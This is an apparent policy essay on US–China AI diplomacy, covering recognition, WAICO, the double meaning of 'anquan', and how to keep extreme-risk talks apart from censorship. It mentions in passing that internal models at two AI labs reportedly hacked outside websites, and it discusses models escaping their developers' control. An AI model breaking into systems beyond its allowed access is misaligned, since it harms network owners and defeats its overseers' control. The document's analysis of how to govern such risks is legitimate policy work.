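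Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, announced a draft national AI strategy and new cybersecurity laws at the 2026 Shanghai conference, according to Caixin Global. He also asked for better access to advanced models and computing power. He obviously wanted to please his hosts by announcing the strategy in Shanghai, but that does not make its content Chinese. His request fits the motive Hurd called self-interest, because Cambodia needs computing power and China sells it.

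The objection would be stronger if any of these governments had cited the US–China talks when explaining their choices, but Wong and Fedasiuk mention none that did. The timing also makes it unlikely that Laos and Cambodia did, since Wong and Fedasiuk's article appeared in May 2026, two days after Beijing confirmed its plan for new talks. The only earlier session, in Geneva in 2024, ended without a joint statement to cite. For future rules, a critic could look for references to the talks in parliamentary debates and in the notes that ministries publish with draft laws.

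### When the United States stays away

China can more easily play the role of responsible AI power when the United States doesn't compete for it. Many governments sent ministers to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, but Washington sent only working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Chinese delegation presented cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, TNW reports.

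Beijing's message suited its audience. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A minister who wants places for her staff on a Chinese training course has reason to speak well of Chinese leadership whether or not Bessent is meeting Chinese officials.

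Wong and Fedasiuk warn that an American withdrawal leaves other countries to choose between Chinese and European approaches. Their argument supports an American presence at the UN and in standards committees more than it supports bilateral talks, because private US–China discussions of incident reporting offer nothing to countries like Kenya or Indonesia. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has held regular talks with Beijing while rejecting global AI governance, so it has given China standing through the talks while leaving global governance to China.

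But refusing bilateral talks would also give Beijing grounds to criticize Washington. Xi has publicly asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. If Washington declined because a meeting might flatter him, Chinese diplomats could tell every other government that China had offered to discuss the danger and the United States had refused. Ma Zhaoxu was able to speak for consensus at the UN in 2025 largely because the United States was objecting to it. Walking out now would strengthen Beijing's case further, since both governments have announced the dialogue in writing. Washington shouldn't attend a useless meeting just to avoid a complaint that a rival can make about any refusal, but the complaint would offset part of whatever Washington gained by staying away.

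### Is recognition from a rival worth more?

The best reply is that recognition is stronger evidence of a country's standing when it comes from a government with reasons to withhold it. Belarus depends on good relations with Beijing and would probably call China a leader in AI whatever it privately thought, so its signature on the WAICO agreement is weak evidence. The United States restricts China's access to chips and accuses it of misusing AI. When its Treasury secretary says that the two AI superpowers are going to start talking, people have more reason to believe that China is one. Malis and Smith's research on presidential visits supports this, since meetings helped foreign leaders most when Washington often criticised their countries.

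WAICO's membership suggests how much standing Beijing can gain without Washington. The first 37 members listed by SESEC include no G7 or European Union country, nor India, South Korea, Australia or Singapore. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on the list. Iran and Sudan signed through their ambassadors and Vietnam through a chargé d'affaires, a diplomat who stands in for an ambassador, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but China accounts for much of that, and most of the others have limited AI capabilities.

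Tanner and colleagues report that, at a private discussion Brookings helped to organise a week after the signing, speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The speakers were wrong to think it had few African participants, since ten of the 29 original signatories are African. But their main point is fair, because an organisation that no Western government has joined cannot show that China's approach to AI is acceptable to the West.

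A critic could also cite the UN resolution of 2024 as limited evidence that about thirty governments will follow Beijing by itself and that American approval brings in the rest. The 28 countries that first sponsored China's draft are close in number to those that later founded WAICO. But sponsoring a non-binding resolution requires almost nothing of a government, whereas joining an organisation may mean fees, staff and awkward questions from Washington. Many of the later sponsors might also have signed without the United States.

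China was one of 163 delegations in Geneva, but it is one of two in the new dialogue. Adding members to WAICO cannot make China Washington's only counterpart, a position Chinese officials clearly value, judging by how often they describe the two countries as leading AI powers. This position is the part of China's standing that an American refusal to talk could take away. It is also the part that the governments Beijing is courting like least, because they do not want two countries to settle the future of AI between them. Several participants in the Brookings discussion were already worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, would make AI governance look like a contest between two blocs.

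Still, the American signal is most credible as evidence that China is powerful in AI, which few people dispute. In the Public First survey of 15 countries, most respondents already thought China was ahead of the United States. Praise from an American official for China's chatbot rules would be news because nobody expects it, but the two governments' joint passages on AI contain no such praise. The rejoinder therefore describes correctly how recognition works, but the recognition China gets from the talks adds little to what audiences already believe.

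### What would a refusal change?

Between May 2024 and September 2026, American and Chinese officials held no AI dialogue, although Biden and Xi did discuss AI and nuclear weapons in Lima. This gap comes close to a test of the policy that critics of the talks would want. During it, Beijing proposed WAICO and signed up its first members, made its agreement with ASEAN, and promoted its initiative at the UN. In early 2026, more people in seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI than trusted the United States. If refusing to talk was going to hurt China's reputation as an AI power, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

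China's gains in standing after the Geneva talks lapsed don't isolate the effect of refusing to talk, because other things changed too. The Trump administration was leaving international forums during the same period, which helped Beijing. China might have gained less if Washington had refused bilateral talks while competing hard everywhere else. Chinese companies also released much better models in those years, and a good free model probably wins China more support than speeches do. Nobody can observe how much more standing China would have gained if the talks had continued.

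If American recognition made China's projects respectable, governments that had hesitated over WAICO might have started to join after Xi's visit to Washington in September. There was no rush to do so. Guo's figure of 38 founding members in November is only one higher than SESEC's earlier count. This is weak evidence, because governments take months to decide on a treaty and late joiners may not count as founders.

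On balance, the evidence suggests that the worry is overstated, more clearly on validation than on standing. If Washington refused to talk, Beijing would lose its place as Washington's sole counterpart on AI, which it would regret. But a refusal would not change the data centres, the ASEAN agreement, the standards proposals or WAICO's sovereignty principle. Critics who fear the spread of Chinese rules would achieve more by helping a ministry in Cambodia or Laos write different ones.

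A refusal might do more if other governments joined in, but there is little sign that they would. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later, and its president then offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia.

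## Can talks on extreme risks be kept apart from China's censorship rules?

American officials can probably hold AI talks that give Beijing standing as a negotiating partner but very little validation of its model of AI governance. They would have to keep the subject narrow and choose their words carefully, because the same Chinese word is used for preventing an AI accident and for protecting the Communist Party's rule.

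### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, explains the technical side of the problem. Engineers usually use "safety" for harm that a system does to the world around it, and "security" for harm that somebody does to the system. A self-driving car that fails to notice a pedestrian in poor light has a safety problem. If it misses the pedestrian because a hacker altered its software, a security problem caused the safety problem. Chinese engineers call both *anquan* risks, so reviewers may check the car's sensors and forget to ask who can change its software.

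Chinese officials also use *anquan* for political security. China Media Project points out that the 31 risks in China's chatbot standard, from subversion to copyright infringement, are all *anquan* risks. "Controllable" can be just as ambiguous. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that such terms can refer to protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats.

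Suppose the two governments jointly promised to develop "safe and controllable AI". American readers would take this to mean models that obey their operators and refuse to help with weapons. A Chinese official could tell people at home that Washington had endorsed the principle behind China's chatbot rules, and the Chinese text would support that reading. An official at China's national computer emergency centre has already said that Framework 2.0 aims at a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, according to Geopolitechs.

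The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the double meaning often blurs Chinese discussions of extreme risks. It may also have protected the people who raise those risks, since a researcher worried about losing control of AI can use a word the party already approves of. Foreign contact seems to have helped such researchers too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), prominent Chinese experts "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" in China by attending the Bletchley summit and signing a statement on extinction risk, though economic growth remained a higher priority. Critics who object that talks confer legitimacy should count this as a benefit.

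Zhao proposes a partial remedy, keeping *anquan* for safety and using another existing word, *anbao*, for security. The change would start with new papers and textbooks and leave the names of laws and standards alone, so the chatbot rules would keep their present wording. The new word might not stay technical either, because Zhao describes *anbao* as including the protection of social order.

### The case for narrow talks

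Some AI dangers have little to do with what a chatbot says about politics. Biologists in both countries could test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, even if they disagree about Tiananmen.

Singer wants the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for such extreme risks. He compares this to crash-testing cars, though AI tests are still immature and a model can change after its release. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They would not share the prompts that draw out dangerous information or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into a model. Singer also rejects any deal that offers China advanced chips in return for safety promises.

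MacCarthy and Schonander propose a similar exchange and say more explicitly that it should not be a negotiation. Technical officials would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a few risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict open-source AI would stay off the agenda.

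Neither article mentions censorship, but both plans would limit how much the talks validate China's model. If an American and a Chinese official each explain how their laboratories test for bioweapons knowledge, neither has said anything about the other country's laws. Because the exchange involves no bargain, Beijing also has less opportunity to ask for praise in return.

Talks on extreme risks are less separate from censorship when they move from testing models to changing them. MacCarthy and Schonander include mitigation, which covers training a model to behave as intended. A company can use much the same training to make a model refuse questions about nerve gas or about Uyghur culture. An exchange on refusal training could therefore improve Chinese censorship, even if no American official approved of that censorship. Chinese companies already know how to do this training, so the extra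 help would probably be small, but the risk is a reason to begin with testing.

Even the least controversial subjects need definitions. Both governments worry about terrorists using AI, and according to Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese statement from the July conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against this. But the sample questions that China Media Project examined include academic research and public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism". A promise to keep AI from terrorists could therefore cover an exiled artist, a problem the two governments would avoid by promising instead to stop models from helping anyone make a nerve agent.

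Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate twelve topics for US–China talks from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value across both groups, weapons-related misuse, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk scored highest. The participants were his own contacts and people they referred, so the poll is only a rough guide. Still, the leading topics have little to do with political speech, which suggests that the topics with the best prospects are also among the easiest to separate from censorship.

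### Do the two governments' documents overlap?

To find common ground, researchers compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages, sorting the contents by risk and proposed remedy. They found shared concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. They also found agreement that governments should consult a wide range of groups and that AI could itself improve safety.

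The comparison is useful for finding subjects to discuss, but the two governments may not mean the same thing by a subject that appears in both sets of documents. Consultation means something different in a country without independent campaign groups, and using AI to improve public safety can include surveillance. The overlap on unreliable systems is probably the most useful for narrow talks, since a model that gives a power station bad instructions is a problem under either political system.

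Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure such differences in meaning in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They took official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which words appeared within 15 words of each other. Their score is zero when two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and one when they always occur together. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most closely associated with "stability" (0.24), followed by "testing" (0.23) and "rights and interests" (0.23). In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules.

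The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the scores. Guo and Zhang counted words by sliding a 15-word window along each text, so a single mention of a word normally shows up in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so the main American result seems to depend on one sentence. "Stability" appears in 135 windows in the Chinese texts, or about nine mentions, and some of these may not be political. Article 13 of the Interim Measures, for instance, requires companies to provide a "safe, stable and continuous" service, which is mostly about keeping the chatbot running. "Testing" scored almost as high as "stability", so the Chinese texts also offer some support for technical talks.

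The paper's warning against treating shared words as agreement is still sound, because the chatbot standard illustrates it without relying on statistics. The paper recommends finding ways to translate between the different systems. For diplomats, that would mean describing a danger in enough detail that it hardly matters which word they use for "safety".

### Two invented sentences

Negotiators might consider two sentences for a joint statement. The first is "Both sides support secure AI that respects national sovereignty." The second is "Each side will notify the other within 24 hours if a developer in its territory loses control of an AI system that can reach foreign networks."

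The first sentence would greatly help Beijing. "Secure" would become *anquan* in Chinese, and under Xi's initiative, respect for sovereignty means that foreign companies must follow China's content rules in China. Chinese diplomats could tell a minister in Laos or Kenya that even Washington now accepted that principle, and they would be largely right. Washington would get almost nothing in return. It might quote the sentence if a Chinese AI system broke into an American network, but it could object to the break-in without it.

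The duty to report in the second sentence would mainly give Beijing standing, as any warning line between two governments would. Washington would also benefit, because a warning might give a bank or an electricity company time to disconnect its systems before an escaped Chinese model reached them. The September agreement contains no such duty.

This promise would also have drawbacks. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, so the United States might have to send the first notices. Beijing could use those notices to present itself as the more responsible AI power. An early warning might also reveal what an unreleased American model can do.

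"Loses control" also needs a definition. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Chinese experts use the phrase in many different ways. A censor would consider a chatbot that praised the Tiananmen protesters out of control. The negotiators could prevent that reading by limiting the promise to systems that enter outside computers without permission and that their developer cannot promptly stop. The sentence would then contain almost nothing for China's content regulators to quote.

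### Who attends, and who writes the text?

Sending lower-ranking officials would give Beijing less standing, because a meeting of laboratory specialists attracts less attention than one led by a Treasury secretary. It would do little to avoid validating China's rules, since even a senior official can discuss pathogens without praising those rules. Lower-ranking officials would also have less authority. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same difficulty in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are often not the ones who can make decisions. It adds that approval from leaders produces a channel but not a lasting process unless agencies can follow it up.

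MacCarthy and Schonander recommend sending senior officials and technical experts together. They mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. If the US sent someone of equal rank, it would raise China's standing considerably, but if it refused, the experts might have nobody who could approve their work.

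Which agency represents China probably affects how much the talks validate its model more than the rank of its delegates does. If the Cyberspace Administration led the Chinese delegation, American officials would appear to be consulting China's internet censors about safety. But bodies under that agency produced Framework 2.0, China's main document on extreme risks, so excluding the agency could leave out officials who would have to act on the talks. The China AI Safety and Development Association is one possible technical counterpart. Chinese experts with international ties developed this network partly to join discussions of frontier risks. It would be a less politically sensitive choice, but Asia Society finds that no Chinese institution yet has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models.

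A joint text risks validating China's model more than separate readouts do, because each government becomes responsible for every word. With separate readouts, Washington can leave out sovereignty and mention its objections to censorship, but the two accounts may not match. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not confirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Separate readouts also don't help if the Americans borrow Chinese phrases. The White House's account of that summit repeated Beijing's new description of the relationship, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

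An incident channel needs some shared wording so that each government knows when to use it. Washington could agree with Beijing on a short technical document covering which events to report, whom to contact and how quickly, and leave the political description of the talks to each side's readout. That would rule out the kind of grand declaration that the Center for American Progress wants, in which Trump and Xi would state their concern about losing control of AI. Such a declaration need not validate China's rules if it is limited to that concern, though it would again present Xi as an American president's equal.

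### Agenda and vocabulary

Keeping the agenda narrow is probably the most effective way to avoid validating China's model. If the talks never cover misinformation, "healthy" content or chatbot registration, Beijing will have little basis for claiming that Washington approves of its methods. But some useful subjects, such as fake videos and protecting children from AI companions, will have to be discussed elsewhere, because China also uses its rules on both to control content.

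Keeping the agenda narrow will be hard. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In a trade forum, Chinese officials can easily bring the talks back to chips, and American officials may be tempted to say something favorable about Chinese governance in return for a concession on another issue. A separate working group would reduce that temptation, but Beijing might be less interested in a group that could never discuss what Beijing wants most.

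China's state broadcaster has also suggested two conditions for the talks. The first, distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition, fits a narrow agenda well. The second is that Washington show that any rules it proposes bind its own companies, for example through outside audits of Anthropic. This would turn the talks towards a comparison of domestic regulation. The Center for American Progress, which discusses both conditions, thinks the second is mostly met already, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. Even so, American officials who defended their own system in the talks would find it harder to refuse to discuss China's.

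Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, sees incident reporting as a good first step and suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That is a sensible safety question, but it immediately raises the subject of China's registration process, which includes political tests. American negotiators could discuss a test of whether a system helps with cyberattacks and decline to comment on the rest of the process. But if they praised "pre-release review" in general, they would be endorsing the political tests too.

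Chan's idea of "selective sharing" is more cautious. The governments would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more as the arrangement proved successful. This requires few shared principles, though at first Washington might learn little that it could not read in the news. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis suggested that standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic aim than arms control. These are easier to agree on than limits on AI, but they usually consist of the same general words that cause trouble in Chinese.

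Negotiators can help keep talks on extreme risks apart from China's censorship rules by describing events and leaving out adjectives such as "safe", "secure" and "responsible". They should also agree on the Chinese text before publishing the English one, so that translation does not turn a technical promise into a political one. This work is slow, and Beijing may refuse to give up phrases that Xi has used in public.

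Precise wording can also conflict with secrecy. Asia Society explains that an American order of June 2026 set up classified tests to decide which models have dangerous cyber abilities, partly because published thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do. So Washington cannot put its exact thresholds into an agreement with China. But vague terms have failed before. In 2015 the two governments promised not to hack for commercial secrets with the "intent" of helping their companies, and Kimmel says neither trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to report a visible event, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, avoids both problems.

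### Allies and open criticism

Briefing other governments would help, since they are the most likely to misread the talks. An American diplomat could tell officials in Tokyo, Brussels or Nairobi that the agreement covers incidents and testing, and that Washington still opposes China's content rules. Otherwise, some of them may first hear about the agreement from Chinese diplomats. The Center for American Progress expects Washington to consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism for testing or restricting models. Some allies have their own contacts with China, including Britain, which has already held a government dialogue on AI with China, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

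Briefing allies more widely makes leaks more likely, and consulting them takes time. Beijing may also suspect that Washington is organising a coalition against it in the name of safety. Washington could reduce these problems by telling allies what the two sides agreed and keeping the details of incidents private.

American officials might stop criticizing China's censorship to keep the talks going. The obvious protection is for them to keep criticizing it openly, which would also make any claim of American approval easy to refute. But open criticism would not reduce Beijing's standing, because recognition counts for more when it comes from a critic.

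The risk is that China may walk out. Kimmel points out that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet also led to major breaks in contact. China can also ignore a channel without formally leaving it. When the US defense secretary called on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

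Those crises were about Taiwan, deaths and military incidents, and routine criticism of censorship is much milder. Beijing has also put up with measures that hurt it more than such criticism would. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reported that Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in early November 2026. Washington also tightened chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump there. This restraint suggests that a statement about censored chatbots would be unlikely to end the dialogue by itself, although it covered only a few weeks before a summit and Beijing may respond differently later.

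Kimmel thinks the two governments will never agree on censorship, and wants Washington to prepare countermeasures at home and promote American AI abroad. If agreement is that unlikely, there is good reason to keep censorship out of the technical sessions, where arguing about it would use up time and give Chinese delegates a reason to respond with complaints about chips. State Department officials could instead criticize China's censorship publicly and regularly, including in the weeks when the AI specialists meet. A fixed schedule would give Beijing less reason to treat each statement as a new insult, and would make it easy to notice if officials stayed silent for the sake of the talks.
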